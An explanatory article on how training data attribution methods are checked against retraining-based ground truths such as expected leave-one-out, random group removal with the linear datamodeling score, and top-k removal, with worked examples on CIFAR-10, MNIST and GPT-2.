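# Ground truths for evaluating training data attribution: expected leave-one-out, random group removal and top-k removal

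## What attribution scores predict and how they are checked

Training data attribution (TDA) estimates how each example in a training set affected the behaviour of the model trained on it. An attribution method takes a trained model and one of its outputs, and gives every training example a number called an attribution score. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews uses that range from choosing training data to paying the people who supplied it.

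Most methods approximate their scores, so the scores need checking. The direct check is to remove examples from the training set, retrain the model and use the resulting change as the ground truth. A researcher can remove one example and average the effect over several training runs, remove random groups of examples, or remove the examples that the method ranks highest.

### One classifier and one test image

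Many experiments in this literature use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. Suppose a researcher trains ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on those images. The network then correctly classifies a new photograph of a ship, and the researcher wants to know which training images are responsible.

The new photograph is the query, the input whose model output the researcher wants to attribute. The researcher has to express the model's behaviour on the query as a single number, called the measurement. The measurement could be the loss, the penalty that training minimises, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. For classifiers, many papers instead use the correct-class margin, which measures how strongly the network favours the correct class over the rest.

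The choice of measurement can change how training examples are ranked. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The model is simple enough for them to compute the effects of training examples accurately instead of estimating them. When they varied only the measurement, a soft version of the margin gave the same ranking as the loss, because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other. A hard version of the margin and the raw score for a class (its logit) gave significantly different rankings.

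Training also involves chance. The network starts from random weights, sees the images in random order and may use dropout, which switches off random units during training. The training seed stands for all these random choices. Two runs on the same 50,000 images with different seeds produce different networks, and the ship's margin might be 3.3 in one and 2.7 in the other. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the measurement from one run as

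f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε

where S is the training set, ξ the seed, F(S) the average over all seeds, and ε the retraining noise, which averages to zero. An attribution score concerns F. A single retraining reveals only f.

### The counterfactual question and the sign of a score

What would the ship's margin be had certain training images been absent? Write D for the full training set. The score of training image i is then an estimate of

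F(D) − F(D without i)

For example, if the average margin is 3.0 with the full training set and 2.8 without one particular harbour photograph, a perfect method gives that photograph a score of +0.2 (the numbers are invented and the effect is exaggerated). A positive score means that the example supports the measured behaviour, and a negative score means that the example works against that behaviour, as a photograph of a seaplane on water labelled "airplane" might.

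Papers differ in the sign they give attribution scores. *A Survey of Data Attribution* uses positive scores for examples that reinforce the behaviour, and *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), on models for tabular data, likewise subtracts the retrained result from the original one. Li and colleagues subtract the original result from the retrained one, so a supporting example has a negative influence under removal. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the same order as Li and colleagues, but its signs depend on the measurement. Removing a supporting image raises the loss and lowers the margin, so the image's score is positive when measured by loss and negative when measured by margin.

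Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), computed how giving an example slightly more weight affects the loss, then negated the result before comparing it with real removals. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), call supporting examples proponents and the others opponents, while Koh and Liang call them helpful and harmful. A sign error turns a correlation of 0.5 into −0.5 and makes a removal test delete the wrong images.

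### How the main methods compute their scores

Retraining without each image in turn would give the scores directly, but it would take 50,000 training runs for every seed. The methods below avoid this.

**Influence functions** replace removal by a tiny change. They lower the weight of one training example slightly, work out how the optimal parameters would shift, and extrapolate that shift to full removal. The resulting expression is

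∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

where ∇f is the gradient of the measurement, ∇L the gradient of the training example's loss, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. Up to a constant factor, this estimates the measurement without the example minus the measurement with it, so the convention adopted here puts a minus sign in front. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, print the same expression as the effect of giving the example more weight, which strictly has the opposite sign. Formulas in this field need checking before reuse.

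The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique optimum. This is reasonable for logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. The assumption fails for deep networks, and their Hessians are far too large to invert. EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) instead approximates the curvature separately for each layer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that this makes influence functions feasible for language models with billions of parameters but biases the result.

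TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues, shrinks each example's gradient with a random projection and treats the network as a logistic regression on the shrunken gradients. It then applies a good existing formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, and combines the results from a handful of trained models.

**TracIn**, from Pruthi and colleagues, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the loss gradients of the training example and the query, then multiplies it by the learning rate. The score is the sum of these values across checkpoints. A large positive score means that training steps on the example also tended to lower the query's loss.

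The effect of a single gradient step on an example differs from the effect of retraining without it. In the FashionMNIST experiment of Li and colleagues, ranking examples by the effect of a single gradient step gave an order nearly uncorrelated with ranking them by the inverse-Hessian response, the quantity influence functions are based on. Two methods may therefore disagree because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different things.

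**Unrolled differentiation** differentiates the final measurement through every update of the training run. It doesn't require training to have reached an optimum, but it has to keep every intermediate set of parameters in memory. Bae and colleagues propose an approximation, **SOURCE**, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as statistically constant within each. Their experiments used six checkpoints.

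**Embedding similarity** ranks training images by how close their representations in the network are to the query's. It does not simulate retraining. Li and colleagues do show that an inner product of two representations equals the effect of one artificial update to a linear output layer, but that update ignores the training image's label.

### Why plausible examples are not enough

The easiest way to judge a method is to look at the training examples it retrieves. If the top images for a ship image are ships at sea, the method seems to work. Pruthi and colleagues inspected MNIST digits this way and found that TracIn's proponents consistently looked like the query.

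Park and colleagues accept manual inspection as a sanity check but call it subjective and often unreliable, because visual similarity does not fully capture how one image influences the model's behaviour on another. An embedding method is designed to find lookalikes, but removing them may not lower the margin on an image of a ship, since the training set may hold hundreds of other ships that teach the network the same thing. In Park and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier and a language model, methods based on representation similarity or gradient agreement did not meaningfully predict retrained outputs, even though such methods often retrieve convincing examples.

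Finding mislabelled data seems a more objective test, because it is known which labels are wrong. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images to the most plausible wrong class. They then ranked all training images by self-influence, which is an example's score when the query is that same example. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images with TracIn, but less than 50% with influence functions or a third method. Other papers summarise the outcome in one number. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random clean one.

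This test is weak because it uses only self-influence, the score of a training image when that same image is the query. It does not use the training images' scores for the ship. For TracIn, self-influence is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of the example's own gradients, which measures how strongly the example affects the parameters. A wrong label makes this effect strong, but its size does not determine which other images the example affects. A method could therefore find every wrong label and still rank the training images for the ship badly. Deng and colleagues call the task's relevance to evaluating attribution questionable for much the same reason. Pruthi and colleagues themselves point out that mislabelled examples can probably be found without any notion of influence.

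Correcting the mislabeled examples found with TracIn's ranking improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other rankings. This is good evidence that TracIn is useful for cleaning data. But the experiment measured overall accuracy after many corrections, so it doesn't show how removing a particular image would affect a particular query.

Tasks of this kind remain in use partly because retraining takes so much compute. For models too large to retrain many times, *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, offers a substitute test that uses a synthetic set of facts and measures how well attribution retrieves the training texts that logically entail a given fact. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) classes noisy-label detection and data selection as application-specific metrics, which give only a partial picture of attribution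 quality. According to Bae and colleagues, it is also uncertain whether better counterfactual prediction will improve results on such tasks, which is a reason to measure label detection directly when the only goal is to find bad labels.

### From scores to tests by retraining

Each score is for one example, but two of the three retraining tests remove many examples at once. Predicting the result of these tests relies on additivity, the assumption that the effect of a group equals the sum of its members' effects. If three harbour photographs have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05, the method predicts that removing all three lowers the margin by 0.25.

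Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods are additive, meaning that the contributions of individual examples sum to the contribution of the group. Some are additive by axiom. Influence functions are additive implicitly, because they approximate the measurement by a linear function of the example weights. Deng and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail, particularly when a test removes a large part of the training set.

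Researchers use two correlation coefficients to measure how well predictions agree with retraining results. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of their ranks, so only the order counts. Both run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation of the kind measured. Suppose that a method predicts 1, 2, 3 and 10 for four training subsets, and that retraining yields 1, 2, 3 and 4. Spearman gives 1 because the order matches, while Pearson gives about 0.89 because the last prediction lies off the line. Doubling all the predictions changes neither coefficient, so a method can reach a perfect correlation even if its scores have the wrong absolute size.

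In practice the two coefficients are often close. Vary and colleagues computed both for random-subset tests in 220 settings and found that they differed by at most about 0.02. Their explanation is that predictions and retrained outputs approximately follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, under which one coefficient determines the other.

With these pieces in place, the three ground truths compare as follows.

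| Ground truth | Examples removed | Who chooses them | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected leave-one-out (ELOO) | One at a time | The researcher, without regard to the scores | Each score against the change in the measurement, averaged over training seeds |
| Random group removal, summarised by the linear datamodeling score (LDS) | A random part of the training set, often half | Chance | Summed scores against retrained measurements, by Spearman correlation over many subsets |
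| Top-k removal | The k highest-ranked examples for the query | The attribution method under test | The measurement, or the predicted class, before and after removal |

As the third column shows, the removed examples in the first two tests do not depend on the method, so a researcher can retrain once, store the results and score any number of methods against them, including future ones. Top-k removal needs new training runs for each method and query, because the images removed depend on the ranking.

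## Removing one example and averaging over training runs

For a simple statistical model, removing one example and refitting gives an exact, repeatable measure of that example's influence. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate this by estimating chair height from weight using four second-hand chairs. Three of the chairs weigh around 9 kg and the fourth weighs 3 kg. A line fitted to all four predicts that a 10 kg chair is 95 cm tall. Without the light chair, the prediction rises to 100 cm, so the light chair's influence on it is 5 cm.

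Neural networks are less obliging. Suppose that the ship classifier has a margin of 3.3 after one training run on all 50,000 images. The researcher deletes a harbour photograph, trains again and gets 2.7. The single-run leave-one-out effect is

f(D, ξ) − f(D without i, ξ′) = 3.3 − 2.7 = 0.6

where ξ and ξ′ are the seeds of the two runs. But a second run on the full training set could also have produced 2.7, and the researcher cannot tell whether the photograph or the seed caused the drop.

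### Expected leave-one-out as an average treatment effect

Averaging over seeds removes the ambiguity. Expected leave-one-out (ELOO), which Bae and colleagues credit to K and Søgaard, is the difference of two expectations:

ELOO(i) = E[f(D, ξ)] − E[f(D without i, ξ′)]

Expected leave-one-out (ELOO) is the quantity F(D) − F(D without i) from the previous section. In practice, a researcher trains R networks with the example and R without it, then subtracts the second group's average from the first's. Hyperparameters such as learning rate and batch size stay the same in both groups, so an ELOO value is specific to the training recipe as well as the dataset.

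ELOO has the form of an average treatment effect, which is what a randomised drug trial estimates. The training runs correspond to the patients, the harbour photograph to the drug and the margin to the outcome. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so a trial compares group averages. A researcher can come much closer to observing both outcomes with a neural network by training twice with the same seed, once with the photograph and once without. The difference in margin between the two runs is the photograph's effect for that seed. The average of these differences over seeds equals ELOO, because the mean of a difference is the difference of the means.

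"The same seed" needs a definition because deleting an image leaves a gap in the shuffled training order. One program may leave a batch one image short, while another may move every later image forward by one place. This choice can change the effect within a single pair of runs, but it doesn't change the average as long as the runs in each group still come from the same distribution.

### The case against single retrainings

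Early comparisons did not average over training runs. Koh and Liang's 2017 tests of influence functions compared scores with single retrainings, and Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that these tests covered one test example. Averaging hardly matters for logistic regression, which has a single optimum. The one deep network Koh and Liang tested was tiny, with 2,600 parameters.

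In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined how far that success extends. They began with a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. They trained for 60,000 steps, then removed one flower at a time and continued training from the same parameters for 7,500 more steps. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the resulting changes with influence scores across the top sixth of the training flowers. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 when training used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening it to eight layers also lowered the correlation considerably.

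Retraining noise cannot explain these Iris results, because each step used the whole training set, so there was no random batch order, and each retraining started from the same parameters. Basu and colleagues point to the curvature of the loss, which grew with depth and made the linear extrapolation behind influence functions less accurate. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, they found that the effects from leave-one-out retraining were themselves noisy, partly because of how the model trained and converged.

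K and Søgaard tested whether leave-one-out effects are stable across training runs. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST (1,000 training images) and the letter A from B in a similar set, CoMNIST (about 800). For each of 200 test images, they computed the leave-one-out effect of every training image, then repeated this from a different random initialisation with everything else fixed. The two resulting rankings of the training images were almost unrelated, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.037 on MNIST and 0.004 on CoMNIST. When they changed only the data order or only the batch size, the correlation was at most 0.116.

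Most attribution methods gave far more repeatable scores than single-run leave-one-out, the standard researchers judged them by. TracIn's scores on MNIST, for example, correlated at 0.83 across initialisations. Influence functions were an exception, with scores about as unstable as the retraining effects. No method can agree closely with a standard that varies this much between runs, so a low correlation with single-run leave-one-out is weak evidence against a method.

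As a remedy, K and Søgaard trained two separate groups of 20 models, averaged the effects or scores within each group, and correlated the two averages. For comparison, they also correlated the results of single models.

| Quantity | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CoMNIST, Pearson | CoMNIST, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, single models | 0.238 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Leave-one-out, averages of 20 | 0.595 | 0.130 | 0.007 | −0.009 |
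| TracIn, single models | 0.811 | 0.746 | 0.710 | 0.931 |
| TracIn, averages of 20 | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.944 | 0.988 |

On MNIST, averaging raised the Pearson correlation much more than the Spearman correlation. That would happen if a few images had large, repeatable effects while noise still determined the order of the rest. On CoMNIST, even averaging over 20 models did not help. The two groups' top 10% of training images overlapped by 9.75%, close to the 10% expected from unrelated rankings.

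K and Søgaard proposed testing whether methods find deliberately poisoned training examples, and did not recommend leave-one-out as a ground truth, averaged or not. They expected averaged leave-one-out to recover the influence they wanted to measure, but thought the estimate could be noisy with few runs. Their paper, which introduced expected influence scores, therefore gives little support to ELOO as a practical test, at least with 20 runs.

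Nguyen and colleagues consider the average insufficient on its own, because it doesn't show how reliable an effect is. They treat the effect of each training example on each test example as a random variable with a mean and a variance. To estimate both for every pair, they used very small datasets: 150 training and 900 test digits from three MNIST classes, and 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For every training set, they trained ten networks and kept the last five checkpoints of each, which gave 50 models with the example and 50 without it. They then ran a t-test on the differences to get a p-value for each pair, where a high value means that noise dominates the effect.

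When the initialisation varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When only the batch order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so initialisation was the larger source of noise. The average also rose with model size. On the digits, with only the batch order varying, it was 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network, 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer.

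These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. In a well-calibrated test, pairs with no effect would have an average p-value of 0.5, and several of the figures are higher. The test also treats the 2,500 differences between 50 models and 50 others as separate observations, although they come from only 20 training runs. The ordering of the settings does agree with K and Søgaard's finding that initialisation can change leave-one-out effects almost completely.

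In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found a minority of pairs with low noise, and they propose evaluating attribution methods only on those. This makes the test more reliable but narrower, since a method may not perform as well on other pairs as it does on unusually stable ones. Finding the stable pairs also still requires repeated training.

### Signal in the averages

With ten networks in each group, Nguyen and colleagues found no method whose average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects on the digits. The methods may be wrong, or ten runs may be too few to detect a correlation.

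In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training many more networks. They used UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the compressive strength of concrete from eight inputs, and a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained for only 580 steps. For one fixed query, they removed one training example at a time and retrained many times without it. They kept the number of steps the same so that removing an example would not also shorten training.

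The predictions came from exact unrolled differentiation, which estimated what the output of each network trained on the full data would have been without a given example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between individual predictions and individual retrained outputs. The retrained outputs varied widely between seeds, and their distribution looked almost the same whichever example was removed.

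Mlodozeniec and colleagues then averaged the predictions and the retrained outputs over seeds for each removed example. The averages differed only slightly between examples, and the method predicted those differences. The correlation between predicted and actual averages approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but still valid.

They are right for this network, and the result shows that a near-zero correlation does not prove a method has failed. But it comes from one query on a small regression problem, where training is fast enough to repeat hundreds of times, and unrolled differentiation is among the most accurate and compute-intensive methods. The experiment shows that the averages contain a signal and that at least one method can detect it, but not how well methods that need less compute do on larger models.

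### 2,550 training runs of GPT-2

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) extended the test to a language model. The LoRIF method reduces the resources that influence functions need by storing the training examples' gradients in a compressed form. The experiment mainly compares it with LoGRA, an earlier method that stores randomly projected gradients without this further compression.

Li, Le and colleagues took 1,024 training sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used 487 blocks of validation text as queries. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 training sequences at random to remove. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50 chosen sequences. The total was 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs of three epochs each.

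For each query and removed sequence, they subtracted the full-data model's loss from the retrained model's loss and averaged the difference over the 50 seeds. They also averaged the attribution scores over the 50 full-data models. For each query, they then computed the Spearman correlation between the two averages across the 50 removed sequences, and took the mean over queries.

| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval over queries |
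|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

Both methods clearly have some ability to predict the effect of removing a single sequence from a language model's training data. LoRIF's lead of 0.032 is small, and the narrow intervals understate its uncertainty because they come from resampling only the queries. All 487 queries share the same 50 removed sequences and the same trained models, and a different set of 50 sequences could change both correlations. Some noise also remains after averaging over 50 seeds, which tends to lower the measured correlation for both methods. The gap between these values and the 90% on UCI Concrete therefore has several possible causes, including the size of the model, the attribution method and the number of seeds.

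### Why shared seeds reduce noise

All 51 runs with a given seed started from the same parameters and saw the training sequences in the same order and the same batches. Li, Le and colleagues deleted the removed sequence from its batch, leaving seven sequences instead of eight, so that no later batch changed. They also switched off dropout and used deterministic computation. This is the paired design described earlier, and invented margins for the ship show what it achieves:

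| Seed | With the photograph | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 3.12 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 |

The margins vary by more than half a point between seeds, but each pair gives an effect close to 0.2. If the researcher compared the full-data run of seed 1 with the reduced run of seed 2, the effect would seem to be 0.82. The full-data run of seed 2 and the reduced run of seed 1 would give −0.42, which has the wrong sign.

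In general, let σ² be the variance between seeds, the same in both groups, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs that share a seed. With R pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / R

Unrelated seeds correspond to ρ = 0. If ρ is 0.9, pairing gives the same precision with a tenth of the runs. If ρ is near zero, pairing gains almost nothing. This can happen because a missing example alters every update after the point where it would first have appeared, so the two runs may diverge. K and Søgaard's definition of leave-one-out also reuses the initialisation, but their effects still differed almost completely between initialisations. Li, Le and colleagues ran no unpaired version for comparison, so it is unknown how much the stricter pairing helped with GPT-2.

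Sharing seeds with the full-data runs does not by itself improve a ranking, because all 50 effects on a given query subtract the same average full-data loss, which cannot change their order. The ranking benefits because the 50 sets of reduced runs also share seeds with each other. To the extent that these runs stay correlated, a seed that produces a high loss on the query does so in the reduced runs for all 50 removed sequences.

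Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose the seeds of their full-data and retrained models independently and still reached a high correlation. Pairing seeds therefore reduces the number of runs needed, but is unnecessary with enough runs. A later section discusses how many are enough.

### Changes that the mean does not show

ELOO compares only the means of two distributions, so it doesn't detect other differences between them. Suppose the ship's margin is close to 3.0 in every run on the full data. Without one particular photograph, the margin is 3.5 in 90% of runs and −1.5 in the other 10%. The mean is still 3.0, so the photograph's ELOO is zero. But one network in ten now scores another class above "ship", which matters to someone about to train a new classifier.

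Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define distributional influence, which compares the distribution of the measurement with and without the example. The researcher chooses how to compare them. The difference in means gives ELOO. The increase in variance when the example is removed shows whether the example makes training more repeatable. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it responds to changes in both mean and shape.

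In a small regression problem with one input, these definitions rank different examples as most influential. The mean ranks first the point whose removal shifts the average prediction most. Wasserstein distance ranks first a neighbouring point, whose removal shifts the average only modestly but makes the predictions much more uncertain. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to predict which images' removal would change the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

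To see how often the definitions disagree, they removed 20 random subsets of the training data, each a tenth of the whole, and retrained 50 times without each. For each query, they ranked the subsets by their influence as measured by mean, variance and Wasserstein distance. The most influential subsets by mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% on UCI Concrete and 54% on MNIST, but those by mean and by variance overlapped by only 8% and 11%. On UCI Concrete, the mean and variance rankings differed by 129.7 places in total, close to the average of 133 for two random orders of 20 items, so the mean held almost no information about the change in variance. These results are for groups of examples, and the effects of single examples are much smaller and harder to measure.

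The mean still has practical advantages. It has a sign, so it distinguishes supporting from opposing examples, whereas a Wasserstein distance is never negative. The distance between two finite samples is also above zero even when both come from the same distribution, so noise alone can make an example look influential. Current methods also mostly predict means. In the experiments of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well. The mean is a reasonable target for studying which way an example usually pushes the model, but a poor one for studying rare failures or repeatability.

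### The effect in one particular run

Averages of any kind may miss the point for someone who has a single model. If a company has deployed one ship classifier and it makes a mistake, the company may want to know which images led to this mistake in this network. Other seeds would have produced networks that nobody uses. The natural target is then the effect in the run that actually happened:

f(D, ξ₀) − f(D without i, ξ₀)

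where ξ₀ is the seed of the deployed model.

Ilyas and Engstrom use this target in *MAGIC* (2025). They fix the initialisation and the order of the batches, so that the trained model depends only on the training data, and then apply exact unrolled differentiation to that one run. To check a prediction, a researcher retrains with the same seed but without the example. If the computation is deterministic, a single retraining gives the true effect, without the retraining noise that affects ELOO.

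Fixed-run attribution has the advantage of measuring an example's effect on the particular model being studied. ELOO could be zero for an image that raised the margin in half of all runs and lowered it in the other half, even though the image did one or the other in the deployed model. But that effect may be due only to the random seed. In K and Søgaard's experiments, the leave-one-out ranking for one initialisation gave almost no information about the ranking for another. An accurate fixed-run attribution can therefore explain a past model and still be useless for choosing the next model's training data.

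Reproducing a run is also difficult in practice, because it requires the original seed, the batch order and software that gives identical results each time. An outside auditor is unlikely to have all three. Nguyen and colleagues observe that even if we treat the existing model as fixed, the retrained model remains uncertain. This is true whenever the new run may use any seed. Fixing the seed removes the uncertainty by convention, and the convention must also specify how to handle the gap that the removed example leaves in its batch.

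Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite their unpaired result as evidence that good leave-one-out correlations do not require matched training runs. The result supports that conclusion for the average effect, but it is not evidence about whether a method can predict the effect in a given run, where the seeds must match by definition.

### Starting from the finished model

A researcher can also delete the example and continue training from the final parameters for some steps. Basu and colleagues used this procedure for Iris, and according to Nguyen and colleagues, Koh and Liang used it in some of their tests. It needs no new initialisation and takes a fraction of the compute of a full run, and the resulting model stays close to the one the researcher wants to explain.

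*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) examines cases in which influence functions seemed to fail under this test, and concludes that the procedure is not valid for most applications of deep learning. Bae and colleagues give one reason: if the network had not converged, its loss would have changed with further training anyway, and the test counts that change as an effect of removing the example. The change could be measured and subtracted by training a second branch for the same number of steps with the example kept. But the network would still have learned from the example before the test began, and it may not unlearn it in a few thousand steps. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem because the new network is never trained on the example.

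Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), removed the effect of extra training in a different way. They defined a new target, the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of example i, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ B(hⱼ(θ), hⱼ(θₛ)) − (1/N) Lᵢ(θ) + (γ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

N is the number of training examples, θₛ the final parameters and hⱼ(θ) the network's output on training example j. B is a Bregman divergence, which is derived from the loss function and measures the difference between two outputs. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared distance between them. The first term keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to those of the final model. The second raises the loss on the removed example. The third keeps the parameters from moving far, with a strength γ that the researcher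 sets.

The first and third terms are already at their minimum at θₛ, whether or not training had converged. Only the removed example moves the parameters away from θₛ, so further learning from the other examples cannot be mistaken for its effect. Linearizing the solution gives a common form of influence function. On this account, influence functions can be accurate even where they disagree with retraining, because they estimate how the finished model responds to a local change.

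Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this account. In their experiment on the digits, the scores of influence functions and two simpler gradient methods correlated considerably with the effect of one additional training step, but the averaged scores did not correlate with leave-one-out effects. As a ground truth, though, the new target has the weakness that its inventors derived it from the method it would test. It can reveal errors in the approximation of the Hessian, for example, but it cannot show that removing an image before training would have changed the classifier's answer, which is what most people take an attribution score to mean.

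Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions do estimate the effect of retraining when it is viewed in terms of distributions. They prove that if the learning rate decays suitably and training approaches a local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof has other technical conditions but does not require the loss to have a single optimum. On UCI Concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. These results make a good case for using influence functions this way in small networks trained for a long time. The theorem does not cover networks whose training stops well short of convergence. For those, it is safer to interpret influence functions locally until averaged retraining supports the broader interpretation.

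## Removing random groups: the linear datamodeling score

Removing one harbour photograph from 50,000 training images changes the ship's margin so little that variation between seeds easily hides the effect. The change is much larger when 25,000 images are removed at once. In random group removal, a researcher retrains the model on random subsets of the training set and checks whether the attribution scores predict which subsets lead to a high margin. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced alongside TRAK, measures how well the predictions agree with the retrained models' margins as a single number.

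### The procedure

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, each keeping a fraction α of the images. With α = 0.5, every subset has 25,000 images.
2. Train R networks on each subset, with the same hyperparameters but different seeds. This takes M × R training runs.
3. Measure the ship's margin in every network and average it over the R networks for each subset.
4. For each subset, add up the scores of the images it contains. This sum is the attribution method's prediction.
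5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M average margins. This is the LDS for the ship.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other queries and average the correlations.

Write τᵢ for the score of training image i and Sⱼ for the j-th subset. The LDS for one query is then the Spearman correlation, over j = 1 to M, between

Σ τᵢ (over all i in Sⱼ)  and  (1/R) Σ f(Sⱼ, ξᵣ) (over r = 1 to R)

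Suppose that there are only six training images, A to F, with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. A researcher draws four subsets of three images (all numbers are invented):

| Images kept | Sum of scores | Average margin after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| A, C, F | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| B, D, E | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| C, E, F | −0.2 | 2.1 |

The method puts the two middle subsets in the wrong order, so the Spearman correlation is 0.8. The sums are far from the margins, but this doesn't affect the rank correlation.

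*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) calls the ground truth in this test expected leave-some-out (ELSO) retraining, by analogy with expected leave-one-out. It describes the sampled group as the removed one and measures the group's effect relative to a model trained on all the data. Subtracting the same full-data average from every result doesn't change their order, so ELSO gives the same correlation as the procedure above. However, summing scores over the removed images ranks the subsets in exactly the opposite order from summing over the kept images, because the two sums always add up to the same total. A researcher who sums over removed images therefore has to compare the sum with the drop in the measurement, or a perfect method will get a correlation of −1.

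### Usual settings

Most experiments use α = 0.5 and M = 100. The number of seeds varies much more, depending on how long a model takes to train.

| Experiment | Runs per subset (R) | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, image classifiers and a language model (BERT) | 5 | 500 |
| Bae and colleagues, small regression datasets | 100 | 10,000 |
| Bae and colleagues, MNIST and FashionMNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
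| Bae and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Bae and colleagues, BERT and GPT-2 | 5 | 500 |
| Hong and colleagues, handwritten digits | 50 | 5,000 |

Bae and colleagues chose the largest R their compute allowed because the measured LDS rose with R, especially for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. LDS values from experiments with different R therefore can't be compared directly without correcting for retraining noise. To save compute, they trained on only about a tenth of MNIST and FashionMNIST.

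With 100 subsets, the LDS for a single query is imprecise. A method with no predictive power would still typically get a correlation about 0.1 above or below zero. Averaging over many queries helps (both Park and colleagues and Bae and colleagues used up to 2,000), but all queries share the same 100 subsets, so their errors are related. Both groups therefore compute their 95% intervals by resampling the subsets. Resampling only the queries would ignore the variation that comes from which subsets were drawn and make the intervals too narrow.

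Details of the model can also change the LDS. When Park and colleagues tested methods on BERT, they removed the network's last non-linearity, a tanh function that flattens large values, because this raised the score. Bae and colleagues left it in. The two papers' BERT results on the QNLI task are therefore for different networks, even though both papers report the LDS with the same α.

### Datamodels, the source of the test

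The LDS comes from an attempt to predict the result of training without doing the training. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, replaced the whole process of training a network and evaluating it on one query with a simple function. Its input is a list of 50,000 zeros and ones that records which CIFAR-10 images are in the training subset. The content of the images plays no part. The function, called a datamodel, is linear:

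predicted margin = w₀ + Σ wᵢ (over all i in S)

Each weight wᵢ is the amount by which including image i raises the predicted margin. To estimate the weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 ResNet-9 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a regression for every query. Training one network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train about 40,000 a day. The regression included a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Without it, a fit to all 300,000 networks predicted margins for new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

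Ilyas and colleagues then tested the datamodels on random halves they had not used for fitting. They trained 100 networks on each new subset, averaged the margins and compared the averages with the predictions. Across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the Pearson correlation was above 0.99.

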